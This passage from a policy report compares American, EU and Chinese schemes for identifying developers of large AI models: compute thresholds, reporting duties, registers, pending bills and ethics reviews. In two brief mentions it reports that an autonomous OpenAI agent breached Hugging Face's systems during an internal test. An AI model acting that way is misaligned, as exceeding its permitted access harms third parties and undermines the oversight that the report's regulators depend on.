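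At the peak speed given earlier, a cluster of this size contains about 101,000 H100 chips. The H100 is about twice as fast with less precise, 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 chips would be enough at that precision. The order did not specify a precision, so two companies with identical machines could have disagreed about whether they had to report them.

Smaller clusters could also train very large models. A developer using 50,000 H100s at 40% of the lower speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 59 days. It would have had to report the model but not the cluster. Biological models were even harder to detect from hardware reports, since 1,000 H100s could reach 10^23 operations in about three days. Officials would have depended almost entirely on developers to report those models.

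Like a register of chips, a report on a cluster might name the cluster's owner instead of the developer renting it. The order separately addressed part of this problem by telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

### From a survey to quarterly reports

Commerce issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. According to its later proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the survey went to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" dual-use foundation models. Officials therefore had to draw up their own list of companies first, and any company they overlooked would not have received the survey. Commerce did not explain how it had identified the companies or say how many there were.

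The proposal, published in September 2024, would have moved this work to the developers:

1. Each quarter, a developer emails Commerce if it is carrying out, or plans within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations. It does the same if it is acquiring a cluster above the threshold.
2. Commerce sends questions about the training, the ownership and protection of the weights, the results of red-team tests, and anything else that bears on the model's safety or on national security.
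3. The developer replies within 30 days. It has 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven days to answer follow-up questions.
4. When it has nothing more to report, it confirms this every quarter for seven quarters. Then it can stop writing until it has something new.

The reporting duty would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under American law, and anyone located in the United States. It would have applied to universities and research centres as well as companies, and to the foreign branches of American firms, but not to a foreign laboratory with no presence in the country.

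Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It could not rule out zero because all or virtually all existing models had used less computing than the model threshold. Officials could probably have named most of the companies from news reports, but the required reports would have added information about their plans, security and test results.

The proposal also revised the definition of a cluster. Commerce dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre, so a developer could not have avoided reporting by spreading them over neighbouring buildings. But it raised the required connection speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections. Commerce left biological models to a separate survey.

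Under a quarterly schedule, a developer could finish a fast project before having to report it. If a developer with a cluster at the threshold had no training to declare on 15 April but decided five days later to train a model, it could finish around 19 May with the cluster running at 40% of full speed. Its next notice would be due on 15 July, and Commerce might not get answers to its questions until the middle of August. Companies usually plan such runs months ahead, so an honest developer would have given notice long before, but a dishonest one could claim that it had decided late. Commerce would at least have known about the cluster and could have asked what it was for.

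Wilfully failing to provide required information would have been a crime under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the survey and the proposal, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford 100,000 advanced chips, though the threat of prison might worry its executives. By comparison, an organisation that breaks the rules on dangerous pathogens can face a penalty of up to $500,000 for each violation.

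### Thresholds, legal authority, burden and leaks

Commerce invited comments until 11 October 2024. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the rule's computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). Commerce already expected to update the thresholds as the technology changed, but a new threshold would still measure a model's size rather than its danger.

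The order's use of the Defense Production Act was more controversial. Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government secure supplies for national defence. Some Republicans and free-market groups argued that Biden had stretched it to regulate software.

Commerce based its case on the needs of the armed forces and their suppliers. Manufacturers were already using AI in military vehicles, signals intelligence and cyber defence, it argued, and would want the most capable models. The government needed to know how many American companies could make such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure against attack. It also had to prepare for enemies using them to develop weapons. The Act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

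This is a reasonable argument for a survey, and no court tested it before Trump revoked the order. It would be a much weaker basis for a review board, because the power to study an industry does not include the power to stop a project, and section 4.2 did not give Commerce that power. If a company had reported that it was about to train a dangerous system, officials could have asked more questions and warned other agencies, but they would have needed another law to prevent the training.

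The paperwork looks modest for companies of this size. Commerce estimated that it would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is an average of about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's time. Small businesses and most universities would have been exempt in practice because they could not afford the computing. The burden would have grown if the thresholds had stayed fixed while more companies passed them.

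Leaks are the more serious worry, because the replies would have described the security of nearly every leading American developer and so would have been very attractive to a foreign intelligence service. Commerce acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store it. The Defense Production Act bars officials from publishing such information unless the President decides that withholding it is contrary to the interests of national defence, but this does not protect the information from hackers.

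Agencies normally respond to comments when they issue a final rule. Commerce never issued one, so it never answered its critics in detail or settled how it would protect the data.

### What remained after the order

The Republican Party's 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump did so on his first day in office with Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Biden's order had lasted less than 15 months. Commerce took more than ten of those months to propose a rule, and the comment period closed only 101 days before the revocation.

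The quarterly reports therefore never began. Commerce did collect answers to the January 2024 survey, but the law keeps them confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to check who received the questions, who replied or what officials learned. Even a complete survey would soon have been out of date for a review board, because a company's training plans from early 2024 are a poor guide to its plans a year later.

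Trump's revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could order a similar survey as long as Congress kept the Act in force, though that president's successor could cancel it too. If Commerce had finished its rule, the reporting duty would probably have lasted somewhat longer, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it repeals a regulation. A duty written into a statute is harder still to remove, because Congress has to vote to repeal it.

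After the order ended, New York's legislators adopted its threshold of 10^26 operations for their register of large developers. The FRONTIER Act, one of the three federal bills, includes the same threshold.

In 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service, the order expands voluntary oversight of these models for national security but does not require formal licensing. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* also describes the federal safeguards as largely voluntary. Officials can learn a great deal from companies that cooperate with a voluntary scheme, but it doesn't require other companies to identify themselves.

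### Earlier calls for a national register

Before Biden signed his order, several people had asked for something more permanent. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later the law professor Gillian Hadfield, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly wrote the essay *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. In September 2023 senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models register with an independent oversight body, which would also issue licences. McKernon and colleagues described a model register in more detail in 2024.

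Congress did not act on these ideas. Unlike Biden's order, they would give a company a licence or register entry that it could lose. Under the order, a developer gained nothing by reporting except compliance with the law.

In March 2026, Sen. Blackburn's office published a draft bill with a part on registering foreign AI developers and a public registry. Commerce's proposal mostly left these developers out. American officials would have trouble enforcing registration against a developer with no staff, customers or property in the United States.

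### The FRONTIER Act's public register

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would keep a public register of large frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out three tiers, all limited to organisations that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

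| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties, added to those of the tier above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model when deploying it; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
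| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously |

Unlike the answers to Commerce's survey, the register would be public, so rivals, journalists and former employees could notice that a company was missing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, developers would also have to tell Commerce who ultimately owns them. A company that broke the registration rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

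But a developer must meet both financial tests before it has to register. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, which discusses an earlier draft, cites Safe Superintelligence, the company co-founded by Ilya Sutskever, as an example of a well-funded laboratory that could escape the stricter rules because it had no revenue. The bill as introduced kept a revenue test. If such a company spent $3 billion and trained a model above the threshold but sold nothing, it would be a frontier developer in the lowest tier, with no duty to register. If it also kept the model for its own use, it would have no deployment to report. The government might first hear from it after a critical safety incident, such as the theft of the model's weights or a loss of control.

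This gap seems unnecessary in a register meant to find dangerous projects. The revenue test sensibly spares young companies the cost of audits, but registration alone would cost them very little. Congress could require registration from every frontier developer and reserve the heavier duties for the larger ones.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July 2026, shows how a similar test can leave out an unreleased model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had breached Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The agent used an unreleased OpenAI model, which had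 no customers or revenue.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could also fail to cover dangerous smaller models as training methods improve, because it allows the Under Secretary to raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not to lower them. Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and decide whether to raise them. Raising them could keep harmless companies off the register. However, if developers learned to make an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing, the Under Secretary could not lower the computing threshold below 10^26 operations without a new law.

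Biden's order would have given the government earlier notice than the FRONTIER Act would. Commerce's proposal asked for training plans six months ahead, whereas the Act counts an organisation as a frontier developer only once it has started to train a model. The bill would require a large developer's safety framework to cover its decisions about using models internally, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Secretary would need evidence to do this, and the duties in the bill would produce most of it late in a project.

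### Approval before release, or evaluators inside

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get a licence before releasing one, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published by the AI newsletter Transformer. A company that wanted to sell its model would therefore have to identify itself, and customers and competitors could spot an unlicensed model on the market. The licence would be less effective at identifying developers who never release their models. A company would also have finished most of the training by the time it applied.

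Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI developers to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave such checks to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or how much it puts into developing them. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to know about training while it was under way.

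Of the three designs, the SAFE AI Act's therefore seems likely to reveal the most about a company's unreleased work. But its evaluators still need to know which developers to visit. An official inside one laboratory might hear about a project at another, since researchers change jobs and talk to one another, but only by chance. The bill could be combined with a register like the FRONTIER Act's, preferably without a revenue test, and with the old duty to report computing clusters. None of these measures would find a small group doing the kind of early AGI research that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted boards to examine.

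### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. The original FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Trahan then revised the bill without Obernolte. The July version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised version, which Trahan released in summary on 19 November, would let stronger state laws stand. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the rules on registration may still change. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan in early December but had not formally backed the revision.

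Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, presented the bill's outline on 19 November, and Beyer was still asking experts for advice on the wording. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three current versions with support from both parties, though Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

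The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the majority. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its timing uncertain, because a Republican president will still have to sign it (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues write that under the SAFE AI Act the Secretary of Commerce could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Even if Congress passed the Act in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until mid-2028.

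## The European Union's duty to notify large models

In the European Union, developers have had to notify the authorities about their largest models since 2 August 2025. The duty comes from the AI Act, which applies in all 27 member states, so no single leader can cancel it as Trump cancelled Biden's order. It covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, paid or free, wherever the developer is based. The European Commission, the Union's executive, enforces the duty through its AI Office.

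### From a training plan to a public list

The duty applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

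The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure, and the European Commission's guidelines add the practical details:

1. Before starting a large training run, the developer estimates how much computing the model will need in total.
2. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the developer keeps watching the total and notifies the Commission once it knows that the model will pass the threshold.
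3. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method behind it.
4. The developer can attach arguments that this particular model poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects them, and the developer's duties apply in the meantime.
5. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk and keeps it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

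According to the Act's preamble, such early notice is possible because developers allocate computing well in advance and so can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

However, a company with a big cluster can do a lot of training in two weeks. At half their peak speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 2.3 days. A developer that claimed to have decided late could finish before the deadline, as it could under Commerce's quarterly schedule. Even an honest developer can begin training without the Commission's permission.

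The Commission learns little more from the notification than who the developer is and how large the model will be. The AI Office can separately request the kind of detail that Commerce wanted from American developers, such as test results and security measures. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from intruders and report serious incidents.

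### Arguing that a model is not dangerous

A developer that wants an exemption has to supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test scores. The European Commission does not accept the argument that safety measures have made a powerful model harmless, because it sees those measures as a way of managing a risk the model still poses. If the Commission grants an exemption and the facts later change substantially, the developer has to notify it again.

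A developer can instead argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. The standard rises as the leading models improve, so a model that once had high-impact capabilities may later fall below the standard without becoming any safer. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon could still do so after better models appeared. The Commission could still designate the model on other grounds, but it would have to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

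### When the Commission acts first

If the Commission discovers a model that a developer should have notified, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk. The developer's duties then apply from the date the model met the condition, even if the Commission found out later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million. The American rule had a maximum fine of $10,000, though violators could also face prison.

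The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computing. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

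This power could catch some dangerous models that the threshold misses, but officials seem to have put off refining it. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) cites an internal document in which the Commission appears to have given the designation criteria a lower priority for that year.

Outside experts can prompt a designation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a body of 60 independent specialists who advise on classification and warn the AI Office about systemic risks. According to RGPD's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, the panel can issue a formal warning, known as a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The AI Office can then use its investigative powers.

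Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which means at least 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The alert must also give a point of contact at the developer. The panel is therefore better able to correct the classification of a known model than to report a project whose developer is unknown. Its power to issue alerts began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*.

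### Counting the operations

The threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which includes more than the main training run. Under the European Commission's guidelines, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities, with several exceptions.

| Counts towards the total | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Tests of the finished model, including red-team tests |
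| Later training by the same developer, even after release | Training a separate model that scores the main model's answers |
| Generating private artificial training data | Generating artificial data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training a stronger "parent" model from which this one learns |

All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, a point that Biden's order left open.

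The exception for parent models matters because of distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose a developer uses the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, to write one trillion tokens of private training text. This takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. The developer then trains a 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including the new text, which takes another 4.2 × 10^24 operations. The official total for the smaller model is 5.0 × 10^24, half the European threshold. If the parent's training also counted, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25, about four times the threshold.

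The exception exists because one parent model can be used to train many smaller ones, and counting the parent's training each time would bring many small and possibly harmless models above the threshold. But some of the smaller models may inherit a dangerous ability, which would not be apparent from their size. If the parent belongs to another company, the smaller model's developer may not know how much computing was used to train the parent.

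### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model generally becomes responsible for the result, as its provider, if the changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission. A company that cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original took uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

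This test produces an odd result for very large models. A third of the computing used to train Llama 3.1-405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. A company that trained a new model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission, but one that used the same amount to modify Llama would not meet the one-third test. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the changes were significant enough to make the company a provider.

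According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify models become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares thousands of businesses that slightly adjust models for their own customers from a provider's duties. But removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, so someone could make a released model more dangerous while staying far below the threshold for becoming a provider.

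### Military systems and research

Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A company that built a system only for a defence ministry would not have to notify the Commission, however dangerous the system was. The exclusion would not cover a model that the company also sold to civilian customers.

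The same article excludes models built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, explains that the definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before their release.

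The research exclusions seem to conflict with the duty to give notice before training. The guidelines address this by treating a model's lifecycle as beginning at the start of its large training run. A developer that intends to sell the model must notify the Commission at that point, even though the model is still under development. A developer that never intends to sell its model has a stronger claim to the exclusion. The duty does not cover small experiments in either case.

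### Models that stay inside the company

There is a legal dispute over whether a developer must give notice of a model that it keeps for its own use. The Act applies to models "placed on the market", which it defines in terms of supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. A company that uses its own model arguably doesn't supply it to anyone. IAPP's guide states the general rule, without qualification, that the Act regulates only models that developers place on the European market.

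The European Commission interprets this more broadly in its guidelines, counting a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The table applies this reading to hypothetical models, all above the threshold.

| What the developer does with the model | Likely result under the guidelines |
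|---|---|
| Plans to sell it in Europe after training | It must notify the Commission before or soon after training starts |
| Uses it to run an essential part of a European chatbot service | It must notify, even if customers never reach the model directly |
| Uses it to screen job applicants in Europe | It probably must notify, because the screening affects their rights |
| Uses it to design the company's next model | Unclear, because this could be an essential process or excluded research |
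| Studies it in a laboratory that has no products | It probably does not have to notify |

Recital 97 of the Act gives the Commission's view some support. It exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, which implies that other internal uses can count. But a recital explains a law and cannot create a duty by itself. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

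The answer matters most when a company trains a very strong model, keeps it in-house, and uses it to teach a smaller one that it sells, a technique called distillation. If the narrow reading is correct, the company might not have to notify the Commission of either model, since the first is not on the market and the second is below the threshold. On the Commission's reading, the company would probably have to notify it of the first model, because teaching the second is essential to the product. The Commission would still have to find out that the first model existed.

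The Act was written to regulate a market, so under any interpretation it is harder to apply to a laboratory with no customers. Safe Superintelligence, the company without revenue mentioned in the last section, could train a model in the United States and never offer a service in Europe. A review board would still very much want to know about such a model.

### How well computing indicates danger

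Training compute triggers most of the European system's procedures, so the system's success depends heavily on how well compute indicates danger. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is. The Commission chose this measure because developers can calculate it fairly easily and because one number reflects both model size and the amount of training data.

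The best argument for a threshold based on training compute is that officials can apply it early. Developers have a compute budget at the start of a project, but nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists, and performance scores are available only when much of the work is done. A compute budget is also harder to dispute than a prediction about whether a project might lead to AGI, and officials can check it against records of chips and electricity. The threshold is useful if it helps officials decide which developers to question, even if it does not prove that a model is dangerous.

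Better training methods can weaken the threshold quickly. At the slowest rate in Barnett's range, a factor of 3 a year, an ability that took 10^25 operations to produce would take about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. At the fastest rate, a factor of 60 a year, it would take about 2.8 × 10^21, few enough that a university could afford to train a model that would once have needed one of the largest clusters in the world.

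Distillation has a similar effect, as the worked example showed, and so does computing after training. A company can give a model more time to reason about each question, let it make many attempts, or connect it to software that helps it plan and use tools, none of which adds to the training total. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that a model below the threshold could pose systemic risk through its reach, its scalability or the software around it.

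The threshold also covers too many models. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, assumed that only about five to 15 developers would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they suggest that 10^25 operations may have been a suitable threshold when it applied to a handful of models, but they doubt it will remain suitable.

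Raising the threshold would shorten the list but miss more of the efficient models, and lowering it would do the opposite, so no single number can solve both problems. Article 51 allows the Commission to amend the threshold and to add other measures, such as performance on standard tests. American officials would have less freedom under the FRONTIER Act, which would let them only raise the threshold.

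Designation is meant to make up for the threshold's weaknesses, but it works only on models that the Commission already knows about. The Commission would probably learn of a strong model below 10^25 operations if the developer released it, because outsiders could test it. If the developer kept it private, the threshold would not require a notification and the experts would have nothing to test. Compute is therefore a reasonable way to find the largest commercial projects, but it is likely to miss small or secret ones.

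### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not investigate or fine developers for breaking these rules until 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

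One set of requests covered safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. These requests went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in an interview reported by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Virkkunen said a second set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies, while Mondaq reported more than 30. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received questions, but the Commission has not published a full list of recipients.

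Public sources do not make clear whether the Commission has published the list of models that Article 52 requires, which developers have sent notifications, or whether the Commission has designated any model itself. Without those facts, outsiders cannot compare the notifications with Epoch AI's list of large models to see which developers are missing. The number of companies that received safety questions, about ten, roughly indicates how many developers the AI Office considers most advanced, but some may not have notified the Commission of any models, and others may have notified it of several.

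The code of practice is not a substitute for the list, because a company can sign it without having a model above the threshold, and a company with such a model must notify the Commission even if it refuses to sign. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, X has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed.

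Even if every developer complies, the notifications could omit some older models for now. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into line with the Act. All 33 models that Epoch AI placed above the threshold date from before August 2025, so the extra time applies to any of them that were on the European market by then.

The AI Office is fairly small for this work. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that, before enforcement began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Forty specialists could probably keep in close contact with ten companies. If developers offered in Europe all of the 103 to 306 large models forecast for the end of 2028, there would be about three to eight models for each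 member of the safety unit.

Officials may also know who the developers are without being able to judge their work. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office still depends partly on the companies' own criteria for what is safe and when they have tested enough. Lena wants a public classification of these choices so that officials could compare them across companies. Hungary has proposed putting European safety teams inside the laboratories.

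The AI Office's most promising tools for finding undeclared projects may be those that gather information from other people. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists a complaints service, a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. An employee could use the whistleblower tool to report a large model that their company had never declared.

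Officials had no such warning in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its new powers more actively. OpenAI was already one of the world's best-known developers, so the Commission's difficulty was learning what OpenAI's models were doing.

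## China's ethics committees and filing registers

Chinese regulations are stricter on paper than the European Union's, which require a developer to tell officials about a large model but not to get approval to train it. Since 1 December 2023, organisations in China that do sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics committee, which must approve risky projects before they begin. For three kinds of AI project, a panel of outside experts must also agree. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, keeps two registers, one for algorithms and one for generative AI services.

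### Who needs a committee

Ten Chinese ministries and scientific bodies issued the trial measures on ethics review in September 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English version in *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The measures apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies. An organisation must have an ethics committee if it works in a field such as medicine or AI and its research touches on "sensitive" ethical areas. The measures do not define "sensitive", so an AI company largely decides for itself whether it needs a committee.

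Unlike the American rules on genetic research, the Chinese measures apply regardless of who funds the work. They also do not exclude military research, and one of the ten issuing bodies belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. But work involving state secrets must follow the laws on secrecy, so an ordinary committee might never see a secret military project.

A committee needs at least seven members, including scientists from the field, specialists in ethics and law, and people from other organisations. An organisation without a suitable committee can ask another organisation's committee to do the review.

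Before starting work, the project's leader submits the plan, funding sources, likely risks and precautions to the ethics committee. The committee weighs the risks against the project's scientific and social value. If the project involves algorithms, the committee also considers whether they are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present. After approval, the committee reviews the project at least once a year and can suspend or stop it.

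Yampolskiy and Fox wanted AI boards to have much the same powers. But a Chinese committee belongs to the organisation it oversees, which pays for its staff and offices. The measures require organisations to protect the committee's independence, and they let anyone complain to the government about a violation. Starting a project without the required approval is an offence, as is forging documents to obtain it. The measures leave the penalties to other laws.

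### The list for expert review

Some projects need a second review by experts from outside the organisation. The 2023 list has seven items. Four concern biology and medicine, such as altering the genes of human embryos, and three concern AI:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
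- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve safety or health risks

The list omits training compute, weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A large language model probably belongs under the second item, because people could use it to produce persuasive text in bulk. A model built to find flaws in software fits none of the three items well, although it might be far more dangerous than most chatbots.

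The organisation's own committee decides whether a project is on the list. Its decision depends heavily on how it interprets phrases such as "highly autonomous", which the measures do not define.

### Measures for AI alone

In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published draft measures on ethics review for AI. Ten departments issued the final version, still labelled a trial, on 20 March 2026, and it took effect the same day, according to the official Chinese text. The ministry announced it two weeks later, as Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported.

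The 2026 measures keep the same three AI items for expert review but require more technical information. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an unofficial translation with commentary, applicants must describe the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and intended users. Committees must include people with expertise in AI and consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Controllability comes closest to the early authors' worries, because the committee asks whether users can intervene in the system's operation and whether the developer has planned for emergencies.

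The measures also provide for service centres, which can review projects for organisations without a capable committee and for people without an employer, so a small start-up cannot avoid review by saying it has nobody to do it.

The translation of the draft in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) shows what officials changed.

| Subject | 2025 draft | 2026 final version |
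|---|---|---|
| Who sets up a committee | Organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" | Organisations that meet the 2023 condition on sensitive research |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use |
| Service centres | No ban on giving both the first and the second review | A centre may not give both reviews of the same project |

The change to the risk assessment matters most for finding dangerous systems, because applicants no longer have an explicit duty to raise possible misuse. Misuse was the danger with the toxicity algorithm reviewed at Stanford, for example. A committee can still ask about misuse under the general rules of 2023.

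### A chemical plant's controller goes to review

Suppose a private company in Suzhou wants to develop an AI system that runs a chemical plant and can open valves or change temperatures without an operator's approval. This is a highly autonomous system in a dangerous setting, so it belongs on the list. The 2023 and 2026 measures together give the following procedure:

1. The project's leader sends the company's committee the plan, a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a promise to follow the ethical rules.
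2. The committee accepts the application and holds a meeting of at least five members. If exactly five attend, four must vote in favour. The committee normally has 30 days to decide.
3. If the project passes, the company applies to the provincial government for expert review. (A company owned by the central government would apply to a ministry.)
4. The province forms a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the company's committee. Two-thirds of the panel must approve, and the province has 30 days to reply.
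5. The committee makes the final decision on the basis of the experts' opinion.
6. Within 30 days of approval, the company enters the project on a national platform, with its plan and the results of both reviews.
7. The committee checks the project at least every six months, and the company reports on it each year. A major change in the risks requires a new review by both the committee and the experts.

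The two reviews could take about 60 days, plus any extensions and the time to prepare the paperwork. The province would learn of the project before work began, which is earlier than American officials would learn of a model under the FRONTIER Act.

The company could avoid the expert panel by describing the system differently. If it said that an operator would supervise every important step, its committee might conclude that the system was not highly autonomous. The province would then receive no application, and the project would not go on the national platform.

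### The exemption for filed services

Under Article 26 of the 2026 measures, officials may also waive expert review for projects that must already go through filing, registration or licensing, if that process checks compliance with ethical rules. In its explanation of the measures, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) says this will reduce the burden on companies.

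The exemption could cover many of the language models on the list, since public chatbots already have to go through filing. For these models, outside scrutiny would probably begin when a service launches rather than when development starts. The developer's own committee would still review the project beforehand, but a government panel might not.

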